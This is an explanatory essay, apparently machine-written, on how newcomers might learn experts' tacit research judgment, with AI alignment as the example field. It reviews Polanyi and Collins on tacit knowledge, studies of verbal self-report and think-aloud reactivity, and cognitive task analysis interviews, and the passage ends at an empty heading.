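# Learning research judgment from experts' think-aloud records, interviews and public diaries, with AI alignment as the case

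## What is tacit research judgment, and why is it hard to write down?

Research judgment is the ability to make good research decisions that no rule settles, such as which problem to take on, which odd result to pursue, and when to stop. Researchers often call it research taste. Much of it is tacit, meaning that researchers act on it but have not put it into words, and perhaps cannot. That makes it hard to teach. A student can learn a paper's findings by reading it, but the paper leaves out most of the choices that led to them, and its authors may not be able to reconstruct those choices when asked.

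Psychologists who study expertise have developed methods for drawing out tacit knowledge. In a think-aloud protocol, a person voices their thoughts while doing a task, without stopping to explain them. In cognitive task analysis, researchers interview and observe skilled people to identify the cues, goals and decisions behind their performance. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, do something similar informally when they record themselves at work, keep public diaries and write essays on how to choose a problem. How much a newcomer can learn from this material depends partly on what research judgment is.

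### Research taste

In 2025, Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, defined research taste deliberately broadly, as the intuitions and judgments that guide a researcher's open-ended decisions throughout a project. Choosing the problem is the most visible of these decisions. Others are telling an interesting anomaly from noise, designing an experiment that cleanly separates two hypotheses, and working out which claim from a messy set of findings deserves a reader's attention.

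Nanda divides research taste into four components. Intuition is the fast gut feeling that a direction is promising or that an explanation is too simple. A conceptual framework is deep knowledge of the field that a researcher can reason through step by step. In Nanda's specialty, the study of what happens inside neural networks, this includes knowing how the networks process text and what researchers can learn from each technique. The strategic picture is a sense of which problems matter, what others have tried and what would count as new. Conviction is the confidence to keep going through setbacks. Nanda is wary of it because people tend to become confident well before their intuitions are good enough to justify it.

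*Research Taste*, an index of posts on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish, defines taste more narrowly, as only the intuition that steers people towards productive lines of inquiry. Taste in this sense is tacit almost by definition. Nanda's version combines intuition with a conceptual framework and a strategic picture. A textbook can hold a good part of the framework, and an essay can set out the strategic picture, but intuition may be hard to convey in either. Someone who feels that they lack taste might therefore be missing something they could learn by reading.

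Small differences in judgment matter because they compound. L Rudolf L, who interviewed researchers about what makes them good at their work, gives the example of a theorem whose proof takes four steps. Someone with an 80% chance of picking the right move at each step succeeds with probability 0.8⁴, about 41%. Someone with a 60% chance succeeds with probability 0.6⁴, about 13%. On average, the first person needs between two and three attempts and the second nearly eight, a serious difference if each attempt takes a month. Over ten steps, their chances of success would be roughly 11% and 0.6%.

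These are illustrative numbers, and the sum assumes that the steps are independent and that one wrong move sinks the attempt. Real researchers often notice a bad turn and back up, which narrows the gap. (Noticing a bad turn is, of course, also a matter of judgment.)

### Tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His slogan was "we can know more than we can tell", which the philosophical critique *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes from a later book. For example, we recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, also gives a formula for staying upright on a bicycle, though nobody learns to ride from it: steer towards the side you are falling to, on a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of your speed divided by the angle of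 imbalance.

Polanyi had research in mind from the start, and wrote that no rules can account for how someone finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. In a passage from *The Tacit Dimension*, reproduced in Rekveld's *more Meno*, he describes seeing a good problem as sensing that scattered particulars hang together before anyone understands how. He thought this resolved the paradox in Plato's *Meno*, which says that if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem, and if you don't know, you can't expect to find it. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, a reply to him, argues that the paradox can be avoided without appealing to tacit knowing. If so, Polanyi did not prove that finding problems *has* to be tacit, but the objection does not refute his observation that good researchers do it without rules they can state.

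Polanyi still thought advice could be useful. Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020) quotes lines from his *Personal Knowledge* in which he calls the rules of an art "maxims" and says they help only a person who can fit them into practical knowledge of the art. For example, "Try the simplest case first" is good advice for someone who can already tell which case is simplest.

Polanyi was vague about the sense in which tacit knowledge "cannot" be put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied physicists at work since the early 1970s, thinks there are several senses. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he separates relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge, which differ in whether writing or film could capture them.

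Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, either because they are keeping it secret or because it hasn't occurred to them that someone else needs it. For example, a researcher may always look at raw data before computing an average but never have thought this worth saying. Writing can capture such knowledge a bit at a time, once somebody asks the right question. Film may do better, because a camera records details that nobody thought to mention, though the viewer still has to notice them.

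Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins holds that science can in principle explain it, and has suggested that a robot with fast enough reactions might ride by following Polanyi's formula for balancing. A written account can therefore explain the skill, and film can show the movement, but a person must still practise to acquire it. In research done at a computer, the nearest equivalent is probably trained perception. Polanyi's example was medical students, who struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung.

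Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. Collins's example is a master baker's judgment of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. He thinks that no one can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may prove him wrong tomorrow. Writing and film can preserve a group's past verdicts, but if Collins is right, they cannot give someone the ability to judge the next case as the group would, which takes time spent among its members. A field's current sense of what makes a question interesting, or evidence convincing, seems to be knowledge of this kind.

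Collins adds that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to someone who lacks them. Someone who fails to reproduce an expert's work from a text cannot tell whether they needed one more sentence of explanation or a year in the right laboratory.

### The laser builders

Collins (1974) began with a case where success was easy to see. In *The TEA Set*, he followed the spread of a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Other groups had failed at such pressures because the electrical discharge that powers the laser tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory avoided this by firing very short pulses across the axis of the beam, and announced the device in 1970. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories, two in government and five in universities, that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people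 at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories where the technique had come from.

Every laboratory that learned to build a working laser learned from one that already had one, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using only written sources, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Attempts often failed even after a visit, and people went back to learn more. Two respondents had tried without success to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser. One group built what they thought was an exact copy of a working laser, but gave up when it didn't work and they couldn't say why.

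Collins later explained one of these failures in an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the top electrode, but not that the wire between them must be short. People working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the long wire had too much inductance (opposition to a rapid change in current) for the laser to fire. People who had visited a working laser built an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode, copying the one they had seen.

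*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises a fair doubt about this example. At first the builders did not know that the lead mattered, and the short lead was a by-product of copying, so it is not clear that anybody had *knowledge* of it, tacit or otherwise.

One source laboratory also passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this machining impossible, and Collins estimates that it needlessly lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had meanwhile filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Newcomers had learned from experts both a vital feature that nobody understood and an unnecessary demand for precision, and they could not tell which was which.

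The study shows less about the limits of writing than its reputation might suggest. It shows that the writing available in 1971 was not enough for builders, but it does not establish that no writing could have been. Some of the failure was deliberate. Collins had no doubt that the early articles were meant as claims to priority and little else. Some respondents said that those articles would have misled a builder more than they helped, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always proves you have done the thing and never enables anyone else to do it. Some hosts answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. (In 2021 Collins recalled that the journals had carried very good information, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier account.) A later article gave scale drawings, tool-making instructions and part numbers. An American laboratory that set out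 to follow it still began by telephoning its authors, and changed the electrode material as a result. When Collins wrote, he did not yet know how the attempt would end. He also acknowledged that he had picked an unusually suitable case, a new field in which much of the knowledge was embodied in visible objects.

A later case comes closer to research taste. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, watched physicists at Glasgow try to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. They succeeded in 1999, after exchanging visits with the Moscow group. Their leader said that the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to be tempted to accept a value when several runs in a morning agreed on it. Their Russian colleague would go on for days, varying the set-up by tiny amounts, before he believed such a result. He also worked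 faster where speed did no harm, roughly halving the time spent pumping air out of the chamber for exploratory runs.

These are judgments about when to stop and where to be careful. The Russians' writings had already described the principle of the clamp that held the crystal's thread, but as Collins points out, there is no exact language for how much care is enough. As a partial remedy, he proposes that papers could add a few lines stating how many runs the first success took and how many a success takes now. In his made-up example, the first success took about 165 runs over 17 months, and a later one takes around seven runs. A reader with those figures would at least know not to give up after a morning of failed runs.

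### Automaticity

Experts leave some knowledge unsaid because they have little access to it, rather than through secrecy or oversight. With practice, a skill can come to run without attention, which is called automaticity. People can more or less report what they attend to, so they can report little about decisions that have become automatic. Polanyi similarly argued that we can tell what we focus on, but are unsure or ignorant of what we merely rely on while focusing on something else. A learner driver, for example, starts by carrying out the manual's instructions one at a time and eventually stops focusing on them.

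Typing demonstrates this clearly. In *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013) asked practised typists where the keys are. According to HealthDay's *Skilled typing may rely on more than knowing the keys* (2013), 100 people took a short typing test, then had 80 seconds to write the letters on a blank keyboard. They typed 72 words a minute on average, with 94% accuracy, but got only 57% of the key locations right on the blank keyboard. When the experimenters asked about one key at a time, the figure rose to 79%.

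People may learn some skills without ever putting them into words. Vanderbilt University (2013) reports a further experiment in which 24 skilled typists learned the Dvorak layout, which puts the letters in different places. Once they were reasonably proficient, they could locate only 17 letters, about as well as typists do on the ordinary layout, though they had hardly had time to forget. This complicates the usual account, in which beginners know the rules and lose sight of them as skill grows. If research judgment is partly learned this way, asking an expert to remember how they first learned to spot a bad result will not help much.

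Doing a task seems to help people say what they know about it. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), typists judged the direction of one letter from another while imagining the keyboard, while looking at it, or after typing the pair. Those who imagined it were slower and less accurate than both other groups. This modestly supports questioning experts while they work rather than afterwards.

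Typing becomes automatic more easily than research judgment does, though. A typist makes the same keystroke many thousands of times and learns of a mistake almost at once, whereas a researcher rarely chooses a project and may wait months to find out whether the choice was good. Automaticity probably explains quick tactical calls, such as seeing at a glance that a plot looks wrong, better than it explains the choice of a project, which people deliberate over at length. That deliberation gives them something to report, though the report may not be accurate.

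### Four kinds of record

Apprenticeship is the traditional way to learn what is hard to write down. Matuschak, in *Domains involving tacit knowledge often rely on apprenticeship*, names research and design as fields that people find hard to learn without a mentor. Polanyi, in a passage that appears in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, says that an apprentice who imitates a master picks up rules the master does not explicitly know, but only by surrendering to the example "to that extent uncritically". The banister rail example suggests that such uncritical imitation has risks.

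Records of experts' work can give people without a mentor some of what they would get from working alongside one. LessWrong lists several from AI alignment, including Thomas Kwa's research journal, an interview with Caspar Oesterheld about conceptual research, and Paul Christiano's essay on his methodology. These records differ in ways that affect what they can capture.

| Record | Timing | Who selects the content | Does anyone ask for reasons? |
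|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud recording | During the work, before anyone knows the outcome | Nobody, ideally: the researcher voices whatever comes to mind | No; the instruction is to voice thoughts without explaining them |
| Diary | During the project, often at the end of a day or session | The researcher | No; the researcher may offer some |
| Interview | Usually afterwards, sometimes years later | The interviewer through the questions, the researcher through the answers | Yes |
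| Essay | Usually after several projects, with outcomes known | The author | No, but authors usually supply them, often as general advice |

A recording of the bench would have shown the laser's short lead, but nothing would have marked it out from the rest of the apparatus. A diarist might have noted that the frame was a nuisance to build. An interviewer could have uncovered the lead's role by asking why the capacitor was up there, but might well have got a wrong answer. Someone writing an essay on building lasers would have had no reason to mention the lead.

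## Can people report their own thinking accurately?

People can usually give reasonable-sounding explanations for their choices, but those explanations can be false. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes by which they judge, choose and solve problems. On their view, people explaining a choice infer what would plausibly lead someone to make it, much as an onlooker would, even though it feels like looking inward. If they are right, a researcher's explanation for dropping a project may mostly reflect their beliefs about when projects ought to be dropped.

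### Confident reasons that are wrong

Nisbett and Wilson set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shop and asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical and lay in a row, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When asked whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no, and most seemed worried that they had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer was mad.

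Nisbett and Wilson found this position effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence shoppers through the smell of the garments. They conceded that some people might have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish, and that position may have been only one of several causes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, objects that sceptics who rely on this experiment confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is the proper target of introspection. A shopper might have been right that the last pair *seemed* better made, and wrong only about why it seemed so. But a novice who hears an expert say that a result "seemed off" often needs to know what gave that impression.

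Another of their experiments supports the idea that people guess at causes. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Cutting it made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it increased the impact. Readers who had not seen the passage predicted nearly the same effect when shown it afterwards, so people who had read the scene with the passage answered no more accurately than people who only imagined doing so.

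Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier that is closer to research. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and Maier asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they found it, they gave answers like "It just dawned on me." Slightly less than a third of them mentioned the moving cord under persistent questioning.

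Even those people may have been guessing. Maier had first shown some participants another hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found helped no one. All of these participants said the twirling weight had helped them and denied that the useful hint had played any part.

One participant, a psychology professor, said that the solution came to him along with an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he had the image and that it may have helped, but they do not accept that it was the process that solved the problem. They think people confuse the intermediate thoughts they can report with the processing that produces those thoughts.

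Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to justify a choice they had not made. The experimenter held up two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter had hidden a card showing the opposite face behind each photograph, and so could hand over the face the participant had turned down (*Choice Blindness summary*, 2011). The experimenter then asked participants to explain their choice. Participants often failed to notice the switch and explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. According to the British Psychological Society, interviews afterwards confirmed that these participants had missed the switch, rather than noticing it and being afraid to say so.

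*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented this "choice blindness" as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people cited but nobody was carrying forward. The method removes some of the ambiguity in the stockings study. If someone says they chose a face for its smile, but the face they chose was not smiling, the smile cannot have been the reason. But choosing between strangers' faces is a quick decision with nothing at stake. A researcher who has spent a week weighing two projects would surely notice if someone swapped the one they chose for the other.

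### When explanations are likely to be right

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the causes of their behavior and feelings accurately when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and there are few other plausible candidates. Among the causes they thought people were likely to miss was the absence of something. For example, you may sense that someone dislikes you because they haven't acted friendly, but find it hard to identify that as the reason for your impression. Reports should be less accurate after a delay, because people forget what was in front of them and fill the gap with a more stereotyped story.

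Nisbett and Wilson's best evidence of accurate self-report came from studies of professionals. These studies had asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how much weight they gave to each piece of evidence, then estimated the actual weights statistically from their judgments. The two sets of weights differed seriously, but in almost every study they corresponded to some extent. Nisbett and Wilson attributed the correspondence to training. They argued that clinicians learn formal rules for diagnosis, so they can give roughly the right weights without observing themselves. As a check, they proposed asking each stockbroker what weights a neighbouring stockbroker would use. If those weights predicted the first stockbroker's decisions as well as the self-reported weights did, the self-report would have added nothing.

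The same check would suit accounts of research judgment, because researchers also learn official reasons for what they do. A researcher who says "I ran the control to rule out a confound" may be right, but any trained colleague would have guessed the same reason. A reason that a colleague would not have predicted is more informative, provided there is some independent sign that it is true.

Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. The critics also reanalysed one such study, by Nisbett and Bellows, and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own processes. They thought it more productive to ask under what conditions people have access. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves written that their experiments did not show that people could *never* be accurate, and that testing this would mean interrupting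 a process as it happened or telling people in advance to watch their own thinking.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), Ericsson and Simon defend a model of verbal reports that they first published in 1980 and developed in a 1984 book. They treat thinking as a sequence of thoughts with processing in between. While a person attends to a thought, it is in short-term memory, which holds the few things they currently have in mind, and they can say it aloud. The processing that brings up the next thought does not pass through short-term memory, and a skill that has become automatic leaves little or no trace there. People can therefore report many of their thoughts in order, but not the processing that led from one to the next.

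The model distinguishes three levels of verbalization by how much extra work speaking requires:

- At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person simply says it.
- At Level 2, the thought is in some other form, such as an image, and the person has to put it into words. This takes time but should not change what they think next.
- At Level 3, the person has to explain their thoughts, or report something they would not otherwise have attended to. This requires new thoughts, which can change the course of the old ones.

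Thinking aloud covers the first two levels. In Ericsson and Simon's example, someone thinking aloud while multiplying 24 by 36 might say "carry the 2", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". A listener can work out that 144 is 24 times 6 and 720 is 24 times 30, though the speaker never says so. If the experimenter had asked for an explanation, the speaker might have said that they split 36 into 30 and 6 because round numbers are easier. That explanation would be more useful to a pupil, but the speaker would have had to stop multiplying and think about their method. Ericsson and Simon argue that explaining also pushes people towards more orderly and rigorous strategies, because these are easier to communicate.

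Asking people to say what they are thinking is different from asking them to explain why they did something. People, especially students, are used to explaining themselves to others, so experimenters who want participants to think aloud tell them to concentrate on the task and give them warm-up problems for practice. The resulting speech is mostly fragments, and speakers rarely correct their mistakes, so a recording that sounds like a good lecture is probably not a think-aloud protocol.

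Ericsson and Simon disagree with Nisbett and Wilson less than they seem to. The shoppers had to explain their choice afterwards, and the position of the stockings had probably never been among their thoughts. Ericsson and Simon's model predicts poor answers to such a question. Nisbett and Wilson agreed that people know what they are attending to, and neither side claims that people can observe the processing between thoughts.

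They do differ in how much they expect to learn from experts. Ericsson and Simon hold that experts have not automated their thinking, and that they voice planning, evaluation and reasoning that contribute to their success. Their leading example is the work of Adriaan de Groot, who gave strong chess players positions from unfamiliar games and asked them to choose a move while thinking aloud. Later research confirmed that people who do well at this task also tend to do well in tournaments. Some research decisions are like choosing a chess move, where players can say which moves they are considering, and others are like typing, where people may not know where the keys are. Even so, Ericsson and Simon accept that a think-aloud protocol is often a relatively incomplete record of the knowledge and processes behind a performance.

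### Does speaking change the thinking?

Reactivity is a change in how someone thinks or performs caused by having to report on it. The usual test compares people who think aloud during a task with people who do the same task in silence. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, ran such a test with 24 students, who each did four tasks in separate sessions of 45 test problems. The tasks were adding three three-digit numbers mentally, solving five-letter anagrams, picking the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and completing Raven's matrices, which involve finding the missing figure in a visual pattern. Depending on the session, the students worked in silence, thought aloud, or worked silently and then recalled their thoughts.

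| Task | Prediction from Ericsson and Simon's model | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental addition | Possible disruption, because the task already strains short-term memory | Down 14 percentage points | 7% longer |
| Anagrams | Slower at most | No reliable change | 44% longer |
| Gambles | Slower at most | Up 20 percentage points | 22% longer |
| Raven's matrices | Possible disruption, because pictures have to become words | No reliable change | 7% longer |

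(Only the increases in time for anagrams and gambles were statistically reliable.)

Thinking aloud changed accuracy in two of the four tasks, in opposite directions, and the model had correctly predicted an effect in only one of them. Russo and colleagues speculate that students may have taken more care over the tedious multiplication in the gambles because someone would hear their mistakes. Each accuracy figure comes from only six students, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. The researchers recommend adding a silent group to every think-aloud experiment, because nobody can reliably predict which tasks speaking will disturb.

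Retrospective reports, given after the task is over, fared worse. When students could see only their own answers, they made 74% fewer statements about Raven's matrices than students thinking aloud, and 25% fewer about addition problems. When they could see the addition problem again, they made 13.3 statements on average, compared with 10.1 from students thinking aloud. Some of the extra statements may have been real thoughts that the students thinking aloud had no time to voice. More probably, as Russo and colleagues argue, people looked at the problem and reconstructed what they *would* have done. The students gave these reports seconds after each problem. A researcher recalling a decision from last year has had much longer to forget, and also knows how things turned out.

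Expecting to give a report also changed how well some students did, even though they worked in silence. People who know they will have to write up their day's decisions may therefore make them a little differently.

A later meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), which pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, was more reassuring about thinking aloud. Its average effect on performance was indistinguishable from zero (r = −0.03, a correlation where 0 means no effect). Instructions to describe or explain one's thoughts reliably raised performance, and every kind of report tended to slow people down. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, take the main lesson to be that thinking aloud doesn't affect performance unless the instructions demand additional information.

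Ericsson was testing his own model here, but three decades earlier the model had predicted this difference between thinking aloud and explaining. The average does not rule out effects on particular tasks, because gains and losses can cancel. When Russo and colleagues combined their four tasks, they also found no reliable overall difference, despite a large gain in one task and a large loss in another.

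More recently, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, used verbal puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. For example, if you pass the person in second place in a race, what place are you in? (Second, though many people think first.) Among 99 people, they detected no effect of thinking aloud on the number of right or tempting wrong answers. The recordings also revealed something that the answers alone could not. About 20% of correct answers came without audible reflection, while 28.5% of the tempting wrong answers came despite it. So a good decision does not show that someone reasoned their way to it, and a bad one does not show that they failed to think. (Silence is weak evidence of not reflecting, of course, and the people rating the recordings agreed only moderately.)

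### Insight problems and older adults

Thinking aloud may impair performance on some tasks, even if it does not on average. In 1993, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks reported that speaking interferes with insight problems, such as Maier's cords, where the obvious approach fails and the answer tends to arrive suddenly. If they were right, asking researchers to think aloud might suppress some of their best ideas.

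Byrd and colleagues later disputed this, arguing that properly designed think-aloud instructions overcome the problem. They point to work in which speaking helped people find a word that forms a common compound or phrase with three others, such as "tree" for "apple", "family" and "house". Solving that puzzle may take a kind of insight, but it is very different from seeing that a whole research question is badly posed. So it would be sensible to let researchers fall silent when they are stuck, even if this leaves gaps in the recording.

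In another case, thinking aloud improved people's performance. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, compared younger and older adults who worked silently or thought aloud. Thinking aloud raised the older adults' scores on Raven's matrices by the equivalent of about 11 IQ points but did not help the younger adults. A second experiment, with 30 older adults (average age 73), gave the same result. *Thinking Aloud Can Make You Smarter* (2010) lists the effect sizes for the two experiments as 0.73 and 0.92 standard deviations.

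Speaking did not affect the older adults' performance on the other tasks, which included mental multiplication and memory for word pairs. Fox and Charness suspected that speaking helped the older adults ignore irrelevant information, but Double and Birney note that they found no evidence for this when they tested it. The result suggests that reactivity depends on the person as well as the task. Russo and colleagues found no change on the matrices among students, which is consistent with this.

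### Thousands of recordings

Think-aloud studies have usually been small, because someone has to transcribe each recording and classify its contents by hand. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated both steps. They used the Game of 24, in which players try to make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. They assigned 640 people to think aloud over ten problems each, with three minutes per problem, and 60 to a control group without that instruction. Software prompted think-aloud participants to say more when they went quiet.

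A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings. A language model turned each transcript into a graph of the player's search, with a point for each set of available numbers and a line for each operation the player considered. To check these graphs, two of the researchers coded 50 recordings by hand. All seven language models they tried agreed with the human coders less than the humans agreed with each other, though the gap was modest for the best models. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coded the full set in under two hours for $74, which would have taken 816 hours at the human coders' pace.

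Some people did not follow the instruction, and the researchers discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the game. Other exclusions left 4,947. People thinking aloud solved 49% of problems, against 53% for the control group on the same problems, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). They also took about seven seconds longer on average. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that speaking did not change people's basic approach. A small loss of accuracy remains possible, particularly as the control group was small.

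The graphs showed where players went wrong. Players solved 20% of the problems that required division and 59% of the rest. Of the players who failed the division problems, 47% never tried dividing, and judging by what they said aloud, it had not occurred to them. Players rarely worked backwards by setting an intermediate goal, such as making two factors of 24. They succeeded 65% of the time when they set exactly one such goal and 53% when they set none, although this pattern was weaker or absent when other language models did the coding.

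A similar analysis of many researchers tackling one problem might reveal options that novices overlook and experts try early, but it would need a richer coding scheme. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that their graphs can't represent remarks like "There has to be some multiplication here." These hunches about where the answer lies are probably the closest thing in the game to research taste.

### What a recording of research can capture

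All of these experiments used tasks that take minutes at most, and most of the tasks had known right answers. No participant chose a research problem or decided whether to abandon one. The findings should apply best to the short decisions within a research session, such as what to plot next or whether to believe a number. They are weaker evidence about judgments that form over weeks, partly while the researcher is doing something else.

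Suppose a researcher training a neural network looks at a graph of its errors and says, "This looks like a bug." A think-aloud recording can show what was on the screen, what the researcher had just been considering, and what they checked next. A learner can see that the researcher suspected the code before questioning the theory, and how quickly. But the remark comes from recognizing a pattern, and the features of the graph that prompted it may never have been separate thoughts, in which case thinking aloud would not reveal them.

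Asking a researcher "Why does it look like a bug?" turns thinking aloud into explaining. The answer may be good, but the researcher may name a textbook sign of a bug instead of the feature that prompted the suspicion. Interviewers have more careful ways of asking. Speaking to an audience also encourages explanation, so the same concern applies when someone like Nanda records a research session for others to watch. Viewers may learn more from such a recording, but the researcher may be more methodical than usual.

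An explanation can also be good advice without being a true account of the decision. If sudden drops in error often indicate bugs, a novice benefits from learning this, even if something else made the expert suspicious. One could test whether the drop influenced the expert by using Nisbett and Wilson's method of changing a possible cause and seeing whether the judgment changes. An interviewer could show the expert a similar graph without the sudden drop and see whether they still suspect a bug.

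## How do interviewers draw out what experts leave unsaid?

Even experts who are trying to teach leave out much of what they know. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed three more surgeons using cognitive task analysis (CTA) and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps. They compared this list with transcripts of the lessons to find out what the teachers had omitted.

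| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average number omitted | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The surgeons mentioned about half of the actions, but explained how to perform only 13% of them.

The researchers also gave the three teachers CTA interviews about the same operation. When the surgeons described it in their own way, they covered 20 of the 46 steps on average (44%), slightly more than they had while teaching. When the interviewers prompted them, the average rose to 31 steps (66%), which still left out 15.

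The surgeons may have been able to describe some of the steps they omitted. The researchers worked from transcripts, so a surgeon who silently demonstrated a step would presumably have received no credit for it. A teacher may also skip a step on purpose to avoid overloading a student. But the reference list came from CTA interviews. If such interviews never bring out some steps, the surgeons omitted more than the researchers counted.

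### The 70% figure

People who write about cognitive task analysis (CTA) often claim that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills for research* (Yates, Feldon and Clark, 2011) states this as a general fact in the description of a training workshop, without naming a study. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), who included Yates, wrote more cautiously in a surgical paper, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, that research in several domains suggests experts "often omit critical information" about their judgments and decisions.

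In the cricothyrotomy study, surgeons left out an average of 73% of the decisions. This fits the claim, but the study covered only three surgeons and five decisions. Together, the surgeons had 15 chances to mention a decision and missed about 11. If one surgeon had mentioned one more decision, the average would have been 67%.

A cricothyrotomy also differs from a research project in that surgeons can agree on the steps in advance and face the same few decisions each time. Good research projects have no standard list of decisions, so there is no way to measure what share of them a researcher omits. The study still makes it plausible that experts omit a lot, and that someone who has watched them teach may not realise how much is missing.

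Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is*, studied something much closer to research judgment. Psychology researchers with varying levels of expertise designed simulated experiments, analysed the resulting data and explained how they were solving the problems. Their explanations were largely inaccurate, and inaccurate statements were more frequent when the researchers did more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model or sizing up a situation. False explanations are a harder problem for an interviewer than omissions, because they leave no obvious gap to ask about.

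### The expert blind spot

Experts may omit a step because they no longer notice it, or because they misjudge what a beginner needs to hear. People use the term "expert blind spot" for both, but the evidence behind it concerns misjudging beginners. Nathan and Petrosino (2003) asked trainee teachers how hard students would find different algebra problems. Trainees with more advanced mathematical education were more likely to think students must master equations before they can solve story problems, but students' actual performance did not follow that order.

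*BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) credits Nathan and Petrosino with showing that experts' reasoning becomes automatic, but Nathan and Petrosino studied trainees' opinions about algebra problems, which are not direct evidence for that.

Experts leave out some steps because they think them too obvious to mention, and asking what a beginner would get wrong may be enough to draw these out. Other steps they no longer notice, so the interviewer has to infer them from what the expert could see at the time and did next.

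### The critical decision method

A survey counted over 100 CTA methods, according to Militello's (2026) review of more than 30 years of her work in the field, *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) identifies the critical decision method and applied cognitive task analysis as the two most widely used.

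The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method, in which an interviewer takes an expert back over one difficult incident several times. Brown and colleagues divide the interview, which can take up to two hours, into four "sweeps". Militello thinks that focusing on a real experience helps experts describe accurately and in detail what they would otherwise struggle to put into words.

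In the first sweep, the interviewer asks for an incident in which the expert's own decisions affected the outcome. For a study of indecision, for example, Power and Alison asked emergency commanders to recall a challenging incident in which indecision had been a problem. The expert then tells the story from start to finish. The interviewer interrupts only if the expert wanders off the subject, and at the end asks what happened before the story began and after it finished.

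In the second sweep, the interviewer warns the expert that the notes probably contain mistakes, then tells the story back. The expert gives more detail while correcting the mistakes. Together they draw a timeline and mark the turning points. Power and Alison found it useful to ask commanders to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and name the scenes it would need.

In the third sweep, interviewers return to each turning point with more specific questions. They ask what the expert noticed, what it meant to them, and what they expected to happen next. They also ask what the expert was trying to achieve, what else they considered doing, and what they were unsure about. Some questions are about missing cues, which Nisbett and Wilson thought people were likely to overlook.

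In the fourth sweep, the interviewer asks "what if?" questions. In a study of how hospital doctors refer patients to intensive care, interviewers asked how a novice might have acted, what the doctor would do differently with hindsight, and what advice they would give someone with a similar case. The interviewer can also change one fact about the incident and ask whether the decision would have changed.

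### What interviewers listen for

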